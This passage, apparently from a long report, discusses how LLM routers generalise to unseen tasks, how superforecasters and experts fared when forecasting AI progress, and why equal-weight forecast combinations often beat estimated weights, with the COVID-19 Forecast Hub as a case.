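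The second repair keeps the neighbour rule and changes the embeddings. The researchers fed each query to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, and stopped at layer 21 of 28, before the model had produced any answer. As the new embedding, they used the *hidden state*, the model's internal activity, at the last word of the query. With this change alone, the neighbour rule scored 0.7007 on RouterBench and 0.7731 on SPROUT.

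The hidden state seems to carry more information about the kind of answer a query needs, perhaps because Qwen's developers trained it to respond to instructions, while the original encoder's developers trained theirs to match texts by meaning. On RouterBench, 76.4% of the original encoder's neighbours had the same answer format as the query (multiple choice or free text), compared with 99.9% of the neighbours found with hidden states. On SPROUT, the share was 58.9% with the original encoder and 90.2% with hidden states.

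To check how much of the gain came from format, Torti and colleagues went back to the original embeddings and allowed only neighbours with the right format. This restriction recovered about nine-tenths of the gain on RouterBench but only about a quarter on SPROUT. Nobody has identified what produced the rest. The restriction also changes which families supply the neighbours, so even the RouterBench result may not be due to format alone.

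The gain on RouterBench was narrow in two other ways. Almost 90% of it came from GSM8K, where the score rose from 0.41 to 0.57 as the neighbours shifted from MMLU to programming tasks and conversation. It also came mainly from better predictions of cost rather than reward. Combining the new cost estimates with the old reward estimates gave 0.6965, while combining the old cost estimates with the new reward estimates gave 0.6754. On SPROUT, better reward estimates mattered more.

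The next table shows results on hidden families, first averaged over all 13 penalties and then with cost ignored.

| Rule | RouterBench, average | SPROUT, average | RouterBench, cost ignored | SPROUT, cost ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 | 0.7921 | 0.8445 |
| Neighbours, original embeddings | 0.6615 | 0.7529 | 0.7900 | 0.8035 |
| Family Adaptation, original embeddings | 0.7006 | 0.7603 | 0.7921 | 0.8097 |
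| Neighbours, hidden states | 0.7007 | 0.7731 | 0.7854 | 0.8243 |
| Family Adaptation, hidden states | 0.7157 | 0.7767 | 0.7921 | 0.8163 |

The last two columns matter most to someone who only wants the right answer. None of the routers in the study beat the best single model on unseen families when cost was ignored. On RouterBench some matched it to four decimal places, which suggests they sent almost every question to that model. On SPROUT all of them did worse, by 1 to 6 percentage points.

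To beat the strongest model on accuracy, a router must find the queries that the strongest model gets wrong and a weaker model gets right. There seem to be many, because choosing the right model for every query in hindsight would have scored 0.92 on RouterBench and 0.98 on SPROUT. But each model answered each query only once, and a language model can answer the same query differently each time. Some of these differences between models may therefore be luck that no router could predict.

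### Smaller and larger changes of task

Hiding a whole family is a fairly severe test. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder test and a harder one on a pool of nine models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Its router also uses the hidden states of an open model. A trained network uses these to estimate the probability of success for every model in the pool, including closed models whose internal activity only their developers can see.

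For the milder test, the researchers trained six routers on science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, then tested them on its humanities and social science questions. The routers lost between 0.40 and 5.68 percentage points of accuracy compared with versions trained on the full range of questions. The hidden-state router lost 0.74 points, ending at about 88%. The comparison versions also had more training questions, so some of the loss may come from having less data.

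The harder test used Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions that was left out of the routers' training data. The routers scored 6.37 to 26.20 points lower than when their training included such questions. The router with the smallest loss had scored only 29.8% even with those questions in its training. The hidden-state router fell from 44.3% to 32.9%.

Varshney and colleagues also measured how well each router could tell the questions a model would get right from those it would get wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the unfamiliar exam, the routers that relied on the text of the query scored between 0.54 and 0.55, barely better than guessing. The hidden-state router scored 0.64. When Torti and colleagues adapted the hidden-state router to their own test, it did worse than Family Adaptation with hidden states on RouterBench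 and slightly better on SPROUT, so a more elaborate network will not necessarily solve the problem.

Good results on "unseen tasks" can depend on one task that resembles the training data. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a router called BARP on five tasks and tested it on three others. During training, BARP received only the result of the model it chose for each query, as it would in real use.

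| Unseen task | BARP | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 68.24 | 68.62 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 83.72 | 83.96 |
| HotpotQA (factual questions) | 46.29 | 40.93 |
| Average | 66.08 | 64.50 |

BARP's whole advantage on the unseen tasks came from HotpotQA, and it did slightly worse than the largest model on the other two. Its training data included another set of factual questions, Natural Questions, on which it also beat the largest model easily. Its savings were more impressive, at about $0.47 per thousand queries across all eight tasks, familiar and unseen, compared with $3.29 for the largest model. Two older routers that had learned from every model's results averaged only 44.55 and 52.45 on the unseen tasks, so more complete records did not ensure good results on new tasks.

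*SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between a new dataset and a new domain. It uses 20 small models and 15 datasets from LLMRouterBench, a collection of more than 400,000 model responses. Its router describes each query by answering 16 questions about it, such as whether the task needs mathematics, how many requirements the answer must satisfy and how exact it has to be. A second program learns which models do well on queries with each description. The paper compares this router with one that uses ordinary text embeddings.

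| Test queries | 16-question description | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| New queries from familiar datasets | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| A dataset the router had not seen | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| A domain the router had not seen | 65.7% | 67.3% |

The best single model scored 69.2%, so both routers were better on familiar datasets and worse on everything else. That comparison is a little unfair to the routers, because the researchers picked the best model after seeing its results on all the datasets. Even so, the routers' scores fell sharply when the dataset was new. Much of their success on familiar data seems to come from learning which model suits each dataset. Picking the best model for each dataset in hindsight would have scored 73.9%, more than either router.

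The 16-question router lost another 1.4 points when the domain was new as well as the dataset. Perifanis and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Different datasets often require similar skills, so results on logic puzzles can help a router choose a model for a new set of puzzles, or even for other tasks with many constraints. If the training data contains no mathematics, the router's description of a query can still show that it needs exact calculation in several steps, but the router has no results showing which models calculate well. The text embeddings did not get worse in the new domains, so this extra loss depends on how the router represents a query.

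Mild changes probably also do less harm because a poor choice of model matters little when most of the models would have been right anyway. On 52.5% of the questions Varshney and colleagues used, all nine models in their pool were right. On the humanities questions, even the worst of the six routers trained on science was right more than 80% of the time. The choice of model mattered much more on Humanity's Last Exam, where the routers had the least evidence to base it on.

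A router could also decline to choose a model when its uncertainty about a query is too high. Perifanis and colleagues tested this by setting an uncertainty threshold on familiar data and applying it to new domains. The router rejected about 3% of queries, and accuracy on the rest rose only from 65.32% to 65.38%. The threshold was based on uncertainty in the router's description of the query, and an unfamiliar query can still be easy to describe.

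### Models without scores, and the fallback

A new model is usually easier to handle than a new task, because the company can immediately run the model on old queries whose correct answers it already knows. If the model succeeds on 80% of 250 queries from one family, the 95% margin of error is about ±5 points. For a new task, someone first has to collect suitable queries and work out the right answers.

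Until the company does this, the router has no record of the new model to use. The descriptions in *SeLMRoute* mention no particular model, so they remain valid when the pool changes, but Perifanis and colleagues say the router still needs measured results for each new model. A router that learns only from the models it chooses, as BARP does, must sometimes try a model that doesn't look best. Wei and colleagues built such trials into training by choosing models at random, with better odds for those that seemed stronger. In use, BARP always chooses the model it rates highest, so a company that added a model would have to restart the trials and accept some worse answers while they ran.

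When nobody has scores for the new task, the simplest fallback is to send every query to the model with the highest average score on familiar tasks. The evidence supports this if accuracy is all that matters. A company can also use this fallback as a baseline for judging a router. A router that can't beat the fallback on task families hidden from it is unlikely to help with a really new task.

The fallback still relies on a track record, because it assumes that a model's average over the old tasks is a good guide to the new one. This is often reasonable, but Natural Questions shows how it can fail. The largest model scored 29% there, while BARP, which had trained on such questions, scored 43%. Other models must have been right about many questions that the largest one got wrong. If factual questions had been the new task, a company using the fallback would have missed all of that improvement.

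When cost matters, the fallback also assumes that answers to the new queries will cost about as much as answers to the old ones. On RouterBench's hidden families, the best single model's utility was 0.50 at a cost penalty of 75 and 0.60 at a penalty of 100. Raising the penalty can only lower a given model's utility, so the researchers' rule must have picked a different model for at least one hidden family at the higher penalty, and its pick at the lower penalty must have been a poor one. That model probably looked cheap on the familiar tasks but turned out to be expensive on the new one. The company can see the costs as soon as some answers arrive, even if it takes much longer to learn which answers were right.

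Even the strongest model in the pool may give an unreliable answer. Varshney and colleagues tested nine models on a set of questions, 12.8% of which no model could answer. A router that always picks a model will still send each of those questions to one that can't answer it.

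## A test case: superforecasters and the speed of AI progress

Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that closed within months, about elections, wars and treaties. Since 2022 researchers have also asked them how fast AI will improve, and enough outcomes are now known to show how well those records predicted their accuracy on AI.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change answered 172 questions on subjects ranging from the price of hydrogen to human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Both groups expected AI to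 improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The next table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on four AI tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
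| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

### How far one surprise should shift trust

Suppose a listener is deciding whose view of AI progress to rely on. The Olympiad result was about 3.7 times (8.6/2.3) as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. Under Bayes' rule, the listener should multiply their earlier odds in favor of the experts by this *likelihood ratio*. A listener who began with no preference should now favor the experts by 3.7 to 1. One who began by favoring the superforecasters 4 to 1, because of their records, should now be almost undecided.

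If AI systems had fallen short of gold level, the ratio would have been 97.7/91.4, or 1.07 to 1 in the superforecasters' favor. It would take about 20 such failures to cancel one success. Forecasters who give low probabilities to dramatic events therefore gain trust slowly and can lose it quickly.

The ratio only compares these two views. The experts were badly surprised too, and someone who had said 50% would have gained weight relative to them by a factor of 5.8. The size of the shift also depends on the scoring method. The squared gaps are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, so Hedge with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the experts' relative weight by only about 1%. Bayes' rule is Hedge with a learning rate of 1 and a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. That loss has no upper limit, so it penalizes a confident miss much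 more heavily than the squared gap does.

The four results in the table all depended on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025, so a group that underestimated that pace was likely to miss on every test. Because the results are not independent, multiplying their ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, overstates the strength of the evidence.

A simple model shows how much difference that makes. Suppose AI progress could have been fast or slow, and each of the four results had an 80% chance under fast progress and a 5% chance under slow progress. The average forecasts then imply that the superforecasters gave fast progress a probability of about 6.3% and the experts about 26.1%. The first result favors the experts by 2.5 to 1. The second raises this ratio to 4.0, the third raises it to 4.2, and the fourth hardly changes it, because after two results both groups would be fairly sure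 that progress was fast and would expect the rest. However many more tests the AI systems pass, the ratio can never exceed that of the two starting probabilities, which is about 4.2.

### Equal scores overall

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

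The superforecasters were closer than the experts on climate technology, though both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

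The superforecasters were closer than the experts on climate technology and further off on AI, perhaps because they generally expect less change than specialists do. If so, they may have done better on hydrogen and carbon capture without knowing more about either. Two climate questions are too few to confirm this.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but even it did not clearly beat the trend rule. A listener who chose an advisor by overall score might therefore have picked the no-change rule, which could not have anticipated any of the four AI results.

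The tournament's organizers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run dangers deserve more trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. But participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risks.

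One reason may be that the two sides had made similar short-run predictions. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about the risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Short-run scores cannot distinguish between advisors who disagree mainly about what happens later, as with the two epidemiologists whose early forecasts matched.

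Four months of discussion also did not bring the groups into agreement, although participants could earn money for persuading others. It is unclear how well the participants represent experts and superforecasters in general. Commenters on the announcement cite dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. They also quote the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common.

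### The forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. In the first three rounds, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress.

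The writer Benjamin Todd, who is on the panel, compared many of these forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, while AI experts did somewhat better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* provides newer forecasts for 2026 of the best AI model's *time horizon*. This is the length of software task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

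| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average for any group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 (median superforecaster) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
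| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Panel members made their time-horizon forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Before the survey closed, a model had nearly reached the level they expected for December.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow.

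The wording of a question can make forecasters look better or worse than they were. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains his answers to LEAP's version of the question. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. So Mayland gave only a 2% probability for 2027. That forecast will probably earn an excellent score, even though AI solved a problem in 2026.

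The median LEAP forecasts for 2030 were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. These may also reflect the rules for recognizing a solution as much as the mathematics, since the Clay Institute took seven years to recognize the only earlier solution. But under such rules the chance for 2026 would have been zero, so the 5% forecast for that year was presumably about the mathematics itself.

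### Base rates from a slower period

Good forecasters usually start by asking how often similar things have happened before. Mayland noted that mathematicians had worked on the Millennium problems for about a century on average and had solved one of the seven. That record suggests slow progress, but those mathematicians worked without powerful AI.

Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives reasons to expect forecasters to have trouble with such questions. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a useful habit for short-term questions, and forecasters may have picked it up during a period of fairly slow technological change. They may not know where the habit came from.

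His example is a pandemic or similar disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year. As with the fund that might collapse, we learn little from quiet years, and until the first disaster a forecaster who says 0% even has a slightly better record than one who says 2%. Under the Brier score, the difference stays tiny afterwards too. Over 50 years with one disaster, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome add up to 0.98 for the forecaster who says 2% and 1.00 for the one who says 0%.

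Todd describes a similar difficulty in his own forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would continue at the faster pace or return to the earlier average. He often chose a number halfway between, and the faster pace continued. The compromise was reasonable, but it would have been wrong in either case.

Mayland did not let the base rate keep his forecast low. He gave a 40% probability for 2030, about twice the median of either group. The biggest influence on him was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating. He therefore had to decide, as the listener in this situation does, whether to trust an advisor who might know more.

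### Scores that climb in an S-curve

Benchmark scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. This happens if the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a constant factor. Starting from a score of 2%, one doubling of the odds gives about 4%, and nine doublings give 91%. Someone who sees the first step and expects another two points each time would predict only 20% after nine steps. Todd says he had not fully appreciated this.

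FrontierMath seems to fit the pattern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best score as 2% at the end of 2024 and 40.7% a year later, which means the odds doubled about five times. Another five doublings would bring the score to 96% by the end of 2026. AI had already reached 94% in September, which is much closer to that projection than to the median expert's forecast of 75% by 2030.

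But choosing the starting point requires judgment. OpenAI's o3 model raised the reported score to 24% just after the 2% figure. Going from 24% to 40.7% is only about one doubling of the odds in a year, and another doubling would give 60% by the end of 2026. Both calculations use the same curve and the same final score, so a forecaster at the end of 2025 would have needed some other reason to start from 2% rather than 24%.

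S-curves can also lead forecasters to overestimate progress. Epoch AI describes forecasters who expected one coding test, SWE-Bench Verified, to be on the steep part of its curve. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the result was 80.9%. S-curves also don't explain the misses on company revenue, which has no maximum of 100%.

### How much domain knowledge helped

The experts in the 2022 tournament gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI results, so knowing the field seems to have helped. But many experts later underestimated AI progress too. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

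People who followed AI closely forecast its progress well over a shorter period, even without much seniority. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 forecasters recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, at 40%, and for a test of machine-learning research, at 1.1 compared with an actual score of 1.13. Their forecasts were too low for cybersecurity tasks (62%, compared with an actual 82%) and computer use (60%, compared with 72.6%).

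The comparison doesn't prove that these forecasters had better judgment than the 2022 participants, because they were predicting only one year ahead instead of about three. They were also an unusual group, half of whom expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. But those with shorter timelines were no more accurate than the rest, which suggests that familiarity with current results helped more than a general belief in fast progress.

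Some of the error came from an assumption about what AI can do, which no past score could have tested. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had a similar doubt about language models, but he says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he changed his mind once they could solve important open problems in mathematics. A listener could have asked both men about this assumption in advance, but would still have had to judge whether it was true.

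### Bad luck or a lasting bias

Even good forecasters are sometimes surprised. The superforecasters' four misses from 2022 were all about AI, so they could all come from one piece of bad luck. If the superforecasters were right to give fast progress a 6% chance, there was still a 6% chance that they would look badly wrong on almost every AI question. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", but he also reports that some experts don't think it poses a special problem.

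The later misses are harder to explain this way. By mid-2025, forecasters knew that the 2022 predictions had been too low, and each new forecast started from the latest AI results. An old surprise could not cause a new miss unless forecasters again expected progress to slow down, or progress sped up again. Underestimates in 2022, 2025 and 2026 are therefore stronger evidence of a bias than four misses from the same year. But they are only a few tests in one field, and Todd may have been more likely to notice forecasts that failed dramatically.

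Forecasters missed in both directions. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd's forecast that leading AI companies would earn revenue at a rate of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

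A listener who corrects for the bias by moving every superforecaster's AI prediction to an earlier date could now easily go too far, because the superforecasters are correcting too. On a scale of AI's expected impact on society by 2040, where one point separates a technology of the decade from a technology of the century, they raised their average forecast by 0.39 points in nine months, while experts raised theirs by 0.20. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. They also expected AI to outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work by 2047, slightly sooner than the experts' date of 2050.

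This is little reason to trust superforecasters less about an election or a treaty, because their records cover such questions well. The listener can reduce the weight given to them only on questions about AI capabilities, as in a system of specialists.

### Trust in those who saw it coming

Some people did expect fast progress. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months often took six to 18 months. He also cites an estimate that AI has advanced 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that many readers considered extreme. These people have earned more trust about AI capabilities over the next few years, but not necessarily about politics, employment or catastrophe.

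Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that their records come from a time when the main questions were technical. She examines *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then work as agents, and he came close on the size of the largest training runs. But he feared a larger surge of AI propaganda than occurred, and he expected the internet to split into separate ideological systems, which hasn't happened. *AI 2027* shows a similar pattern. It predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but several still compete independently.

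Nardo thinks forecasters could predict capabilities because they could extend steady trends, even when the results sounded like science fiction. They had no such trend to extend when predicting how voters would respond to job losses or whether the United States and China would negotiate. Her count covers two scenarios with overlapping authors, and deciding whether a broad claim "came true" is partly subjective. Still, it agrees with Epoch AI's survey, where forecasts of benchmark scores were better than forecasts of revenue and public opinion.

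People who always predict rapid change will look good in a period of rapid change, like the reckless forecasters who correctly predicted a crisis. Company leaders also have a commercial reason to sound optimistic. A listener can check for this bias by asking whether the forecaster ever predicted that something would take a long time, and whether it did.

Even an excellent forecaster of AI capabilities might be wrong about how much those capabilities matter. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy, because one thinks the benchmarks mean less.

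A claim about consequences is easier to assess when split into parts. Suppose an advisor gives a 25% chance that extremely capable AI will exist by 2050, and a 4% chance that such AI, if it exists, will cause a catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 1%. If the misses on AI progress persuade a listener to raise the first number to 75% but keep the second, the overall chance rises to 3%. Another advisor might put the second number at 40%, which would raise the overall chance to 30%. The record on AI progress is evidence about the first number but provides very little evidence about the second, where most of the remaining disagreement lies.

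### The evidence on long-range forecasts

A good short-run record may not be evidence of good judgment about 2050. Sempere quotes Tetlock as saying in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict political or economic events ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit.

A later study examined experts' forecasts of easier targets, slow-moving features of world politics, up to 25 years ahead. Sempere reports that the experts achieved a Brier score of 0.07, which he considers fairly good, but the score is hard to interpret without knowing how often changes occurred. If 7.5% of the possible changes happened, someone who said 7.5% every time would also score 0.07 without being able to tell which changes were coming. Long-range forecasting may therefore be possible where things seldom change, but that is little help to someone who fears that things are about to change.

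Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to dangers to humanity's survival, because feedback is slow and good short-run stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to measure how short-run accuracy relates to long-run accuracy. Its organizers plan to compare the same people's accuracy on questions that close in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

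One 2030 question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in the experts' favor, and if he doesn't, it will be about 1.09 to 1 in the superforecasters' favor.

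## Combining advisors whose weights cannot be estimated

Someone who needs an answer now can't wait until 2030 to learn whether superforecasters or experts judge the long run better, but can combine the two groups' forecasts. The median estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 was 9% among superforecasters and 20% among experts, so giving the groups equal weight produces 14.5%. In many fields, equal weights have done as well as weights calculated carefully from past errors, or better.

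### The best weights, if someone knew them

The idea of calculating the best weights goes back to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on combining pairs of forecasts. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, give the general formula for advisors whose errors are neither too high nor too low on average:

w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)

Here w is the list of weights and **1** is a column of ones. Σ is a table of the advisors' error variances (their average squared errors) and of the covariance between each pair. A covariance is the correlation between two advisors' errors multiplied by both standard deviations, and it is positive if they tend to miss in the same direction. With two advisors, error variances v_A and v_B and covariance c, the formula becomes

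weight on A = (v_B − c) / (v_A + v_B − 2c)

Suppose two models, A and B, forecast temperature with error variances of 4 and 5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.67, so the covariance c is 3. The best weight on A is (5 − 3)/(4 + 5 − 6), or two-thirds. The combined forecast then has an error variance of 3.67, compared with 3.75 for the plain mean and 4 for A alone. The plain mean therefore provides about three-quarters of the improvement over A that the best weights provide.

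### Why calculated weights often lose

In practice, the listener has to estimate the variances and the covariance from past errors. Any weight other than two-thirds adds 3 × (weight − 2/3)² to the error variance, so a bad estimate can easily add more than the 0.08 that perfect weights would remove. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the listener picks the weights that would have worked best on n past questions, the expected error variance on the next question is 3.67 × (1 + 1/(n − 2)).

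| Past questions | Estimated weights | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.13 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| 46 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 3.70 | 3.75 |

After ten questions, the estimated weight on A has a standard deviation of about 0.39. It could easily be 0.3, or more than 1, which would give B a negative weight. Combining the two advisors with estimated weights is worse on average than using A alone. Adding advisors makes the problem much worse, because ten advisors have ten variances and 45 correlations to estimate. With 20 past questions, estimating the weights adds 90% to the error variance of the best combination of ten advisors, compared with 6% for two.

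Economists use the name *forecast combination puzzle* for the repeated finding that simple combinations of forecasts outperform sophisticated ones. Stock and Watson coined the name in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). Wang and colleagues report that the pattern still held in the M4 forecasting competition, where a plain average came third on yearly data.

*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* attributes the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights, and supports the common remedy of ignoring correlations and weighting advisors by their variances alone. In the example, this changes the ideal weight on A from 0.67 to 0.56, but reduces the standard deviation of the estimated weight after ten questions to about 0.12. The forecast is then about as good as the plain mean. *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016) adds that estimated weights can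 bias the combined forecast even when every advisor is unbiased.

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They argue that the usual tests often fail to detect a real advantage for calculated weights because of how researchers produce the combinations. More efficient estimation, they argue, avoids the problem where it is feasible. Their example uses daily financial returns, which provide a long record. Their approach may well make calculated weights useful to someone with thousands of scores, but it is little help on a new kind of question for which there are no scores.

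A change of regime is a separate reason to prefer equal weights. Suppose a listener knows the old variances exactly and puts two-thirds of the weight on A, and then the two models swap variances, so that A's is 5 and B's is 4. The plain mean still has an error variance of 3.75, but the old weights now give 4.00. Their error variance was 0.08 lower than the plain mean's before the swap and is 0.25 higher after it. In this example, the listener should switch to the plain mean if the chance of such a swap is above 25%, however long the record is.

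Equal weights are a poor choice when one advisor is much worse than another. If the error variances were 4 and 16 and the errors were uncorrelated, the plain mean would have a variance of 5, which is worse than the better advisor's 4, and weights estimated from only four past questions would beat it on average. Averaging therefore makes sense only when there is no good reason to think the advisors differ much in accuracy on the new question. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) calls equal performance "arguably a plausible default" under such uncertainty. Equal weights are exactly optimal if the advisors are equally accurate and every pair's errors have the same correlation.

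### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub tried both approaches on a disease that was new to every forecaster. From April 2020 it collected weekly forecasts from many research teams and combined them into a single *ensemble* forecast, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of combining the forecasts.

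The teams forecast each state's weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. They stated their uncertainty as *quantiles*. A team's 90% quantile, for example, is a number that it thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. The untrained ensembles took the plain mean or median of all the teams' numbers at each quantile. The trained ensembles used only the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave each a weight proportional to

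exp(−θ × recent score)

Lower scores are better. This is the Hedge formula with a 12-week memory, except that the researchers reset θ every week to the value that would have worked best over those 12 weeks. At θ = 0 the ten teams have equal weights.

Ray and colleagues developed the methods on forecasts through April 2021. They settled on four versions before testing them on new forecasts from 3 May 2021 to 14 March 2022, in the United States and 32 European countries.

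| Forecasts | Better in development | Better in the later test |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths | Trained | Trained |
| US cases | Trained | Untrained |
| European deaths | Not tested | Untrained median |
| European cases | Not tested | Untrained median |

For US deaths, the trained ensemble beat the untrained median in nearly every week. A few teams were consistently good, probably because reported cases rise and fall before deaths do. No team had an equally good early indicator for cases. The teams with the best recent scores on cases were often just extending the current trend, which works very well until the trend changes.

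In July 2021, as the Delta variant spread, a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one in the Hub to predict rapid growth in cases. It had the best score by a wide margin, and the trained ensemble gave it more weight. But the model kept predicting growth as the wave began to recede, and within a few weeks it had the worst score of all. Much the same happened with the Omicron variant in January 2022, when the ensemble gave more weight to a model called JHUAPL-Bucky just as that model stopped being accurate.

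Basing the weights on a longer track record would not obviously have helped, since the model that was best while cases were rising was not the best at the peak. Ray and colleagues suggest making the weights depend on conditions such as whether cases are rising, as a system of specialists does. That requires scores from several earlier waves, which nobody has at the start of a new epidemic.

The researchers also tried limiting the weight of any single team. In a retrospective test, a limit of 20% or 30% greatly improved the trained ensemble's case forecasts, mostly near the peaks, and the Hub adopted a 30% limit in January 2022. A limit of 10%, which gives the top ten teams equal weights, was too strict. They chose these limits after seeing the outcomes, so the improvement may be smaller on new data.

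The European result is weaker evidence against training than it looks, because about half of the teams covered only a few countries. The ten best teams overall therefore often included only a few that forecast any given country.

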